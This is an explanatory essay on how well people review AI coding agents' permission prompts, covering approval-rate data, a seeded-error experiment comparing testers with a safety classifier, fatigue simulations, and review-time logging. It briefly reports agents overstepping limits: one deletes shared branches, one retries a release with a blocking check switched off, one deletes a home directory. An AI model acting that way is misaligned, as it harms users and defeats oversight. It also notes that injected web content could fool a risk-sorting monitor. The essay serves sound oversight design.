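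A dangerous action is often a reasonable step taken too far. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes incidents with the AI company's own coding agent. One user asked it to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project). The agent started deleting branches on a shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In another case, a check blocked a software release, so the agent tried again with the check switched off. Either command might be fine if the user had asked for it, so the person approving it has to understand the command and compare it with what they wanted.

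### What approval rates show

Claude Code's users accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to the March account. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August. The company thinks many users were accepting prompts by reflex.

Users who approve nearly every prompt may be missing dangerous actions, but a high approval rate doesn't prove it, because most actions are safe. Suppose two users each review the same 1,000 prompts, ten of which are for dangerous actions, and each user rejects 30. One rejects nine of the dangerous actions and 21 safe ones that they didn't want. The other rejects 30 at random and will probably catch none of the dangerous ones. Both have an approval rate of 97%.

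Anthropic contrasts this with plans, which users reject 39% of the time. Its *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes plan mode, in which the agent lays out its intended steps and the user can edit them before anything happens. The company finds that users tend to want to exercise judgement at this level. But a plan also contains more to object to. If users object to 3% of individual steps, a plan with 16 independent steps will contain at least one they object to about 39% of the time. Users could therefore reject plans far more often than prompts without reviewing plans any more carefully.

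The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% could mean that users became less careful or that the agent proposed fewer actions they disliked. The rate also leaves out actions that never produced a prompt. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents about approving seven types of action. Of these respondents, 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files, and 36% for connecting to the internet or outside services.

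The figure was similar, at 61%, for developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's finished code. Some dangerous actions leave no trace in the code, so reviewing it carefully can't make up for approving actions without enough care. Only 20% of respondents said they logged or audited what their agents did.

Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make people more careful either. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Perhaps people who approve more freely run into more problems. These figures are self-reported, though, and people may approve some actions quickly because they correctly recognise them as safe.

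Experienced users seem to approve fewer of an agent's actions in advance and interrupt it more often. In an Anthropic study from February 2026, described by the technology news site The Decoder, new users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of turns to 9%. Users who have switched off approval prompts can stop an action only by interrupting, so some of these interruptions probably replaced rejections.

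More interruptions don't necessarily mean people catch more dangerous actions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. An interruption can also come too late, since a deletion can finish before anyone reads about it.

### One dangerous command among many safe ones

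When Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for many Claude Code subscribers in August 2026, it published an experiment that used seeded errors to measure detection. In auto mode, a separate AI system called a classifier checks potentially harmful actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, so the user sees far fewer prompts.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they would be evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but the dangerous command never ran.

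The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate for such testers is probably between 11.5% and 15.7%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published totals also show how often the two agreed:

| | Tester rejected it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

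The testers would have added little as a second check. They caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, compared with about 16 expected from their overall rate. Commands that were hard for the classifier seem to have been hard for people too.

Testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In ordinary use, people reject 3% of all prompts. If testers rejected safe commands at about that rate, then after 50 prompts they were only slightly more likely to reject a dangerous command than a safe one. Anthropic's post doesn't report how often testers rejected safe commands, so it is unclear whether they had stopped noticing danger or had become reluctant to reject anything.

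Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different testers. That could exaggerate the effect of repetition if hasty testers got through more prompts and so were more likely to see the dangerous one late. Fatigue, habituation and the low-prevalence effect are still plausible explanations, the last because dangerous commands were rare by design. The experiment is evidence that people catch less after many prompts, but the post gives no decision times, so it can't show whether spending longer on each prompt would help.

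The 13.6% may not apply to developers working on their own projects. The testers' own files were not at risk, and some may have read the command and approved it because they assumed a test environment was safe. Developers also know their own projects better and may recognise the name of an important database. On the other hand, people often take more care when they know someone is evaluating them.

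Anthropic was using the experiment to justify a change to its product, which is a reason to want an independent replication. In March, the company was more cautious about the classifier. It reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, and that it blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. It also called the switch to auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. This is compatible with the August result, because testers in the experiment reviewed commands in the course of other work, and no group was told to check every command carefully.

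Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and may have chosen differently for risky tasks. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so it doesn't give the risk in an ordinary session in either mode.

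### When the prompt doesn't contain the answer

Some dangerous actions are almost impossible to recognise from the approval prompt. Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or had flaws that could let them do so. The way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with a few involving both.

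One short command in the reports was to run a setup script, which looks routine. Approving it allowed the computer to run whatever was in the script, and the prompt didn't show the script's contents. A user could study the command for five minutes without learning any more about what it would do. The detection curve therefore has a low ceiling, which the user can raise only by opening the script or looking up what the command affects.

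Even when a command shows everything, the sign of danger may be a single character. In another report, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory instead, because "~" is also shorthand for that directory.

These reports can't show how often people catch dangerous actions. Someone who rejects a bad command has little reason to report it publicly, so the collection consists mostly of failures. The reports do show that some failures weren't caused by hurried reading. Some users had turned prompts off and had nothing to review, and others saw a prompt that lacked the information they needed.

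### Can more review let more danger through?

If people become less reliable with each prompt, asking them about everything could do more harm than asking about only the riskiest actions. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explored this idea with a simulation. An automated guard gives each action a risk score. Actions below a chosen score run immediately, and a reviewer sees the rest. If ℓ is the number of reviews so far, the reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action is

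r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer's capacity, C, is the number of reviews they can do before they start making mistakes. After that, each review lowers their chance of catching the next dangerous action by two percentage points, until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, but has a 50% chance of catching one at the 50th review and a 20% chance by the 65th.

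Turan applied this to 125 actions and varied the share that the guard passed to the reviewer.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through when reviewing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In this simulation, reviewing about two-thirds of the actions gave the best balance. Reviewing too few meant the guard let dangerous actions run, while reviewing too many wore out the reviewer before some dangerous actions arrived.

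Turan presents this as a consequence of the assumptions, not a finding about real people. The best share of actions to review also depends heavily on the examples. Turan deliberately chose many hard cases and classed 83 of the 125 actions as dangerous, including 52 that only needed someone's approval. Real agents propose safe actions much more often, so the best share to review would probably be much lower for them.

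Other people might have classified the same actions differently. When Turan had an AI model play three kinds of reviewer, the pragmatic one called 87 of the actions safe and the cautious one only 45. The formula for the simulated reviewer also assumes that the reviewer never recovers after a break and tires by the same amount whether a review takes two seconds or two minutes, so it can't be used to test whether slower decisions would help.

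The assumption that a fresh reviewer never misses anything is especially generous, since testers in Anthropic's experiment missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, with ten dangerous ones spread evenly among them, and the reviewer catches 17% of the dangerous actions in the first 50 they review and 5% after that. Reviewing everything would catch 1.1 dangerous actions on average. Reviewing only the 50 that look riskiest would catch 1.5 if those included nine of the dangerous ones, but only 1.0 if they included six. Asking less often helps only if the guard is good at choosing what to ask about, and in each of these cases more than eight of the ten dangerous actions would get through on average.

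An experiment with real people found no benefit from asking users to approve actions less often. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people with no software background supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which exceeded the user's request, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group decided on all 18. Another saw only ten picked by an AI model, including all seven unwanted ones.

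| | Asked about all 18 | Asked about 10 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 34 | 44 |
| Unwanted actions blocked | 60% | 54% |
| Necessary actions allowed | 94% | 97% |
| Average total time on decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds |

The difference in unwanted actions blocked could easily be due to chance. Eighteen prompts may also be too few to tire anyone, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit in a long working day.

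People in Yan's experiment caught far more than the testers in Anthropic's, probably for several reasons. In Yan's experiment, unwanted actions made up more than a third of the total, and the prompts described each action in plain language instead of showing a command. The two experiments also defined a miss differently. Of the 34 people in Yan's experiment who were asked about everything, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. This counted as a miss because the task didn't include the call, but many users would welcome it. Only seven let the assistant post publicly that the user was travelling.

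### Do slower decisions catch more?

No published study seems to have timed people's decisions on individual permission prompts and compared those times with whether they caught the dangerous actions. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) say in *Let the Agent Do It?* that nobody had studied how developers decide on individual requests as they work. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Participants said they adjusted their scrutiny to the consequences of an action, the importance of the task, their trust in the agent and the time available. A log of real decisions would therefore mix the effect of review time with the effect of risk.

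Yan recorded review time and catches but reported only each group's total time, not whether slower people blocked more unwanted actions. People who were asked about every action spent about 8 seconds per prompt, and people who were asked about 10 actions spent about 12. The second group caught no more unwanted actions. However, a larger share of its prompts concerned unwanted actions, which may take longer to judge, so this isn't a fair test of whether extra time helps.

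The closest evidence concerns finished code. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. People found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the tasks where they missed it.

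The link between time and success remained strong after the researchers adjusted for task order and for repeated results from the same person. But the 10.8 minutes included repairing the defect, and people chose how long to spend. Their confidence did not indicate whether they had checked enough. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

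Better information can shorten a review without making it more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new display of a web-browsing agent's work that showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. With this display, the 12 participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy barely changed, and they were more confident in the agent's answer when they missed an error. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest change in accuracy.

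## How should review time be measured and spent when people oversee AI agents?

Logs of review time are more useful for detecting sham reviews than for confirming real ones, because they show only the most time a reviewer could have spent examining an item. If the item was open for less time than anyone would need to read it, the reviewer didn't read all of it. A longer time proves very little, because the reviewer may have been looking at something else.

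### Two cases of very fast review

The American health insurer Cigna used software to find claims in which the patient's diagnosis didn't match a list of acceptable tests and treatments. Company doctors then signed the denials. According to internal documents seen by the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

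Nobody can open a medical file, read it and reach a judgement in 1.2 seconds. Former Cigna doctors said they signed denials in batches without opening the files, and one said signing 50 took about ten seconds. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details.

Even without timing data, the number of denials would have shown that reviews were brief. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Working on nothing else for eight hours every weekday, that doctor would have had less than ten seconds for each claim.

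These figures matter legally because many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. They don't show how many denials were wrong, since the software may often have been right. An independent reviewer overturned the denial of one patient's $350 vitamin D test, but Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so counting successful appeals would miss most mistakes.

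Search warrants in Utah are a less clear-cut case. A police officer submits a sworn statement, and a judge decides whether it justifies the search. De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025), in *Unwarranted Warrants?*, analysed 33,465 of these reviews from 2017 to 2020, using a state system that records when the judge opens the application and makes a decision. The median review took three minutes and three seconds. Judges approved over 93% of applications the first time, and a tenth of approvals took less than 57 seconds.

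The median approved affidavit contained 979 words. An average adult reads 238 words a minute and would need just over four minutes to read it, but the median approval took two minutes and 50 seconds. Judges may read faster than average, though. At 650 words a minute, which is closer to skimming, the same affidavit takes 90 seconds. So the median time isn't proof that judges skipped anything.

The fastest approvals are stronger evidence. Someone skimming at 650 words a minute gets through about 620 words in 57 seconds, and at least three-quarters of the affidavits were longer. The judge may still have read the important part, because the facts of the case took up about half of a typical affidavit, and the rest included standard wording and the officer's qualifications.

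De Figueiredo and colleagues also found almost no correlation between an affidavit's length and the time a judge spent on it (0.069, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). They took this as further evidence that judges weren't reading everything. But a few applications that judges left open for hours can hide a relationship between length and time in an ordinary correlation. Such cases hardly affect medians, and the study's medians for different kinds of crime suggest that judges did spend longer on longer affidavits.

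| Suspected crime | Median length | Median approval time | Implied words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle | 659 words | 1 min 58 s | 335 |
| Property | 1,149 words | 3 min 22 s | 341 |
| Violent | 1,190 words | 3 min 17 s | 362 |
| Other | 1,403 words | 3 min 25 s | 411 |
| Vice | 1,416 words | 3 min 49 s | 371 |

The last column is approximate because the affidavit of median length may not be the one that took the median time. Judges may also have paid little attention to length within each category. Still, the table suggests that they didn't ignore how much there was to read.

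Utah's judiciary disputes the study, saying in KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants* (2026) that the underlying data contained inaccuracies and that judges spend an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant. Part of the disagreement may be about which average to use. The study's mean was nearly 23 minutes with all cases included, and more than nine minutes after the researchers removed 17 extreme cases. A team that reports only its mean review time could hide many very short reviews.

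Denials took a median of six minutes and 54 seconds, more than twice as long as approvals. Judges had to give a reason before the clock stopped, so some of the extra time went to writing the objection, much as recording a cancer lengthens a mammogram reading. The researchers also didn't know which applications deserved approval, so the study can't show whether slower judges caught more bad ones.

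### How short is too short for an agent's action?

The same calculation works for an AI agent's proposal if it contains enough text:

shortest plausible time = words to read ÷ fastest plausible reading speed

Suppose a reviewer must approve a 260-word email before an agent sends it to customers. At 650 words a minute, a very fast speed, reading it takes 24 seconds. If the log shows that the reviewer approved it after six seconds, they can have read at most a quarter of it. An average reader would need 66 seconds, but a reviewer who took 40 might just read quickly. The minimum review time should be based on the very fast speed because it is meant to identify reviews that can't have been complete.

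A test based on reading speed works badly for short commands. Someone can read a 13-word command in 1.2 seconds, the average time that Cigna's doctors spent on a denial, but working out which files the command would delete may take minutes. A reviewer can pass the test without understanding the command. Reading speed also doesn't account for the time needed to open a script or check a database.

The word count should include only what the reviewer needed to read and had not already seen. Someone who watched the agent draft an email may reasonably approve the final version in two seconds. Counting every word of a standard notice would be the same mistake as dividing a radiologist's time by the number of images, as some lawyers do.

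A useful log must also record when the reviewer opened the item. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends recording when the system notified a reviewer and when the reviewer responded. If a request waits in a queue for an hour and the reviewer approves it two seconds after opening it, those two timestamps make the review look an hour long. De Figueiredo and colleagues chose Utah partly because its data avoided this problem.

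Review time should also carry over when someone reopens an item. Some people who saw early results from the warrant study worried that long reviews might have been recorded as lasting only seconds because the software had logged the judges out. The researchers found no sign of this but admitted that their data probably wouldn't reveal it. Adding up the time and words over a whole session is safer than judging a single approval, since some people read several items before clicking on any of them.

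### What happens when time becomes a target

Employers who measure review time often want less of it. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many software-generated denials they had cleared. An article reposted by PNHP, a group of American doctors who campaign for public health insurance, reports that company dashboards also listed a "handle time" of four minutes for deciding whether to approve treatment in advance. A former Cigna doctor recalled colleagues saying they couldn't review those cases properly in that time.

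A minimum review time can also make the log less useful for finding sham reviews. Suppose reviewers usually look at a prompt for three seconds, and their employer starts questioning any approval that takes less than ten. The easiest response is to look for three seconds, check messages for seven and then click. Attended time stays the same, but anyone reading the log can no longer tell these reviews from careful ones.

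A cluster of approvals at ten or eleven seconds, regardless of the item's length, would suggest that reviewers are waiting for a set time to pass before approving. An employer can make waiting less tempting by using short times only to decide whose work to check more closely, without setting a target or punishing people for being quick. Reviewers who know that short times lead to closer checks may still learn to wait.

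### Using review time as a warning sign

Several proposals from 2026 would treat review time as one sign of declining attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) suggests that AI companies track how often and how long people inspect an agent's output. AWS recommends regularly checking for patterns that suggest reviewers are tired. Neither tested whether such measurements predict missed errors.

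If review time falls while the approval rate stays the same, that is a reason to investigate. Reviewers who used to take 20 seconds, now take five and still approve 97% of actions may have stopped reading. They may also have learned to recognise routine actions, or the agent may have started proposing simpler ones. English mammogram readers sped up without measurably missing more cancers, so a fall in review time doesn't by itself show that reviewers are careless.

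Another warning sign is review time that doesn't rise with complexity. A reviewer who spends four seconds on both a one-line edit and a change to 30 files probably isn't examining the larger change. A team could check for this by comparing the median review time for actions that affect few files or customer accounts with the median for actions that affect many. Means could hide the pattern if a few prompts were left open and forgotten, as may have happened in Utah.

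### Limiting each reviewer's load

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that overseeing agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires. It recommends training people to recognise fatigue and rotating them between tasks to protect their attention. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) similarly warn of oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" when many agents work together.

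Fatigue is a reasonable concern, especially since Anthropic's 1,053 testers caught a smaller share of dangerous commands after 50 prompts. But the experiment didn't test breaks or prompt limits, so it can't show whether reviewers should stop after 30 prompts or 100, or how long their breaks should last.

A team could find a suitable limit by planting known errors at random points in the day and seeing when reviewers start to miss more of them. The number of prompts may be a poor measure of load, since 30 long plans can be more tiring to review than 100 routine edits. Testing limits on both the number of prompts and total review time would be better.

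### Planting dangerous actions

When errors are rare, checking a random sample of ordinary work reveals little about how well reviewers catch them. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives an example involving AI systems that grade work, and the same arithmetic applies to people. If 2% of items are defective, a random sample of 100 contains about two defects, and missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

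Seeded errors give a team more cases for measuring how often reviewers catch errors. As in Anthropic's experiment, the software can show reviewers a dangerous command without running it. The team should count false alarms as well as catches.

It takes many planted errors to measure one reviewer's detection rate reliably. A reviewer who catches 14 of 20 planted errors has a measured rate of 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 88%. If a group catches 140 of 200, the range narrows to about 63% to 76%. Teams will therefore usually learn more about their review process than about which reviewer is best.

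Planted errors may also improve detection, as extra targets did in the letter-search experiments. If so, a team that runs a test for one month and then stops shouldn't expect reviewers to keep catching errors at the measured rate. As in those experiments, any improvement may be limited to the kinds of error the team plants.

Bodkin and colleagues describe a related proposal by Chan and colleagues, "oversight red-teaming", in which an AI company directs an AI system to sabotage research and tests whether the company's oversight catches the attempt. As Bodkin and colleagues describe it, the proposal concentrates on automated monitors. Extending it to human reviewers would test whether people notice what the monitors miss.

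Catching an error is useful only if rejecting the action stops it. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the software goes ahead anyway, from a gate that controls what happens next. A test should therefore also check that a rejected action can't run.

### Asking reviewers what they approved

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing understanding directly. In a comprehension audit, independent experts choose a piece of AI research or engineering work and call in the people responsible at short notice. Those people must explain how it works, why they made the main decisions and how it can fail, without using AI to produce answers. If they can't, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until they fix the problem.

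The audits would cover only a sample. If the people responsible for a quarter of the work don't understand it, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one case. If the figure is 5%, a 99% chance requires 90 audits. These calculations assume that auditors always recognise a lack of understanding. If they recognise it only half the time, the chance in the first example falls to 90%.

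Nobody has tested comprehension audits at an AI company. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias, so the prospect of an audit might make people more careful. But someone can understand a piece of work and still miss an error in it. To find out whether the audits help, a company would need to compare audit results with defects that reviewers later turned out to have missed.

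The proposal comes with data on code review from public AI projects at 224 organisations. Bodkin and colleagues counted the comments people wrote per thousand changed lines of code they reviewed. By June 2026, this rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for code with signs of AI use, and to 46% for other code. They say the decline suggests reduced attention.

Comments per line fell partly because people were also submitting much more code. The median increase among regular contributors was 183%, to about 2.8 times the earlier amount. If the total amount of reviewed code grew by the same factor, reviewers could have written 30% more comments and the rate per line would still have fallen to 46% of its earlier level. The falling rate is therefore as ambiguous as defects per line in the Cisco study.

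A second measure is more reassuring, at least for ordinary contributors. Throughout the period, people reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no signs of AI use. For accounts that submitted at least 300 changes in a quarter, usually with automation, the share fell from about half to below 30%. Some code written with AI shows no sign of it, so the comparison between AI-assisted and other code is approximate.

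A simpler way to check understanding is to ask reviewers for written reasons. The Salt Lake Tribune (2019) reported that groups in Utah wanted the law to require judges to explain in writing why they had approved a warrant. A specific explanation is harder to fake than a minute's wait, but reviewers can paste the same sentence into every approval, so a team would need to read some of the explanations.

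### Two ways to spend 67 minutes

Suppose an agent proposes 400 actions a day. Reviewing each one for a minimum of ten seconds takes about 67 minutes. The team could instead spend that time on the 20 actions with the most serious possible consequences, at 200 seconds each, and let the other 380 run automatically.

Under the earlier detection curve, with T at 60 seconds and a ceiling of 90%, a reviewer catches 14% of the dangerous actions they review for ten seconds and 87% of those they review for 200 seconds. But reviewing 20 actions helps only if the dangerous ones are among them.

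| Share of dangerous actions among the 20 | Share caught overall |
|---|---|
| 5% (20 chosen at random) | 4% |
| 16% | 14% |
| 50% | 43% |
| 80% | 69% |
| 100% | 87% |

The longer reviews catch more if the automatic sorting puts more than about 16% of the dangerous actions among the 20, which is a low threshold. The comparison also favors the ten-second rule, because it assumes people pay attention for the full ten seconds. If they look for three seconds and wait for seven, they catch only 4%. If they spend the first five seconds working out what the agent is doing, they catch 7%.

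The sorting has to be much better when actions are quick to judge. If T is ten seconds, ten-second reviews catch 57% of dangerous actions, and the longer reviews catch more only if the 20 include at least 63% of the dangerous actions. A team reviewing many simple commands might do better to review more of them for less time.

Spending 200 seconds on each action isn't necessarily best either. If T is again 60 seconds, half of the dangerous actions are among the top 20, and another fifth are among the next 20, then reviewing all 40 for 100 seconds each would catch 51% of the dangerous actions. Reviewing only the top 20 for 200 seconds each would catch 43%. Spreading the time over more actions gives some protection against sorting mistakes.

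AWS also recommends sorting actions by risk, arguing that people rubber-stamp approvals when every action is sent to them. It would let an agent read data without asking, require one person's approval for low-risk changes, and apply stricter checks to payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. It offers no data on how well this works.

It also advises against using a language model to do the sorting if the model sees the same untrusted text as the agent. A malicious web page that tricks the agent could also cause the sorter to mark a dangerous action as safe. Fixed rules are harder to fool, but they can miss dangers that depend on context, such as an ordinary command that runs a harmful script. Anthropic's classifier blocked most of the dangerous commands in its experiment, so excluding AI altogether could let more of them through. AWS allows a model to give advice if fixed rules check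 that advice.

Reviewing only 20 actions also assumes that the team can tolerate the mistakes among the other 380. This is more plausible if the agent works on a copy of the files and someone can undo its changes. If the agent can send money or delete the only backup, a person should always review those actions, even on days when there are more than 20.

Randomly checking a few of the 380 unreviewed actions would be a very slow way to test the sorting. Suppose four of the day's 400 actions are dangerous and the sorting misses 0.8 of them on average. A reviewer who checked two of the unreviewed actions every working day would find a dangerous one about once a year. Planting dangerous actions before the sorting stage tests the whole process much faster. If 80% of the planted actions reach a reviewer and the reviewer catches 87% of those, the process should stop about 69% of all planted actions.

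### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act sets duties of human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or border control. A coding agent isn't automatically in this category. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the law requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to do so must be able to:

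- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect when it goes wrong
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
- intervene or stop it safely.

Article 14 sets no minimum review time. It requires oversight measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and use, which would be hard to reduce to one number. For systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces, it generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Some police and border uses can be exempt.

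The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the support they need. The law doesn't limit how many decisions one person can be given, but a company that gave someone thousands a day might struggle to show that it had provided enough support.

These requirements don't apply yet. They were due to take effect for many high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending law came into force on 27 July (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

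It is unclear whether any other law or technical standard sets a minimum time for reviewing an AI system's decisions. Even without a minimum, a log of review times could become evidence in a dispute over whether oversight was effective. If the log showed that someone had approved hundreds of long documents in two seconds each, the company would struggle to argue that the person had read them.
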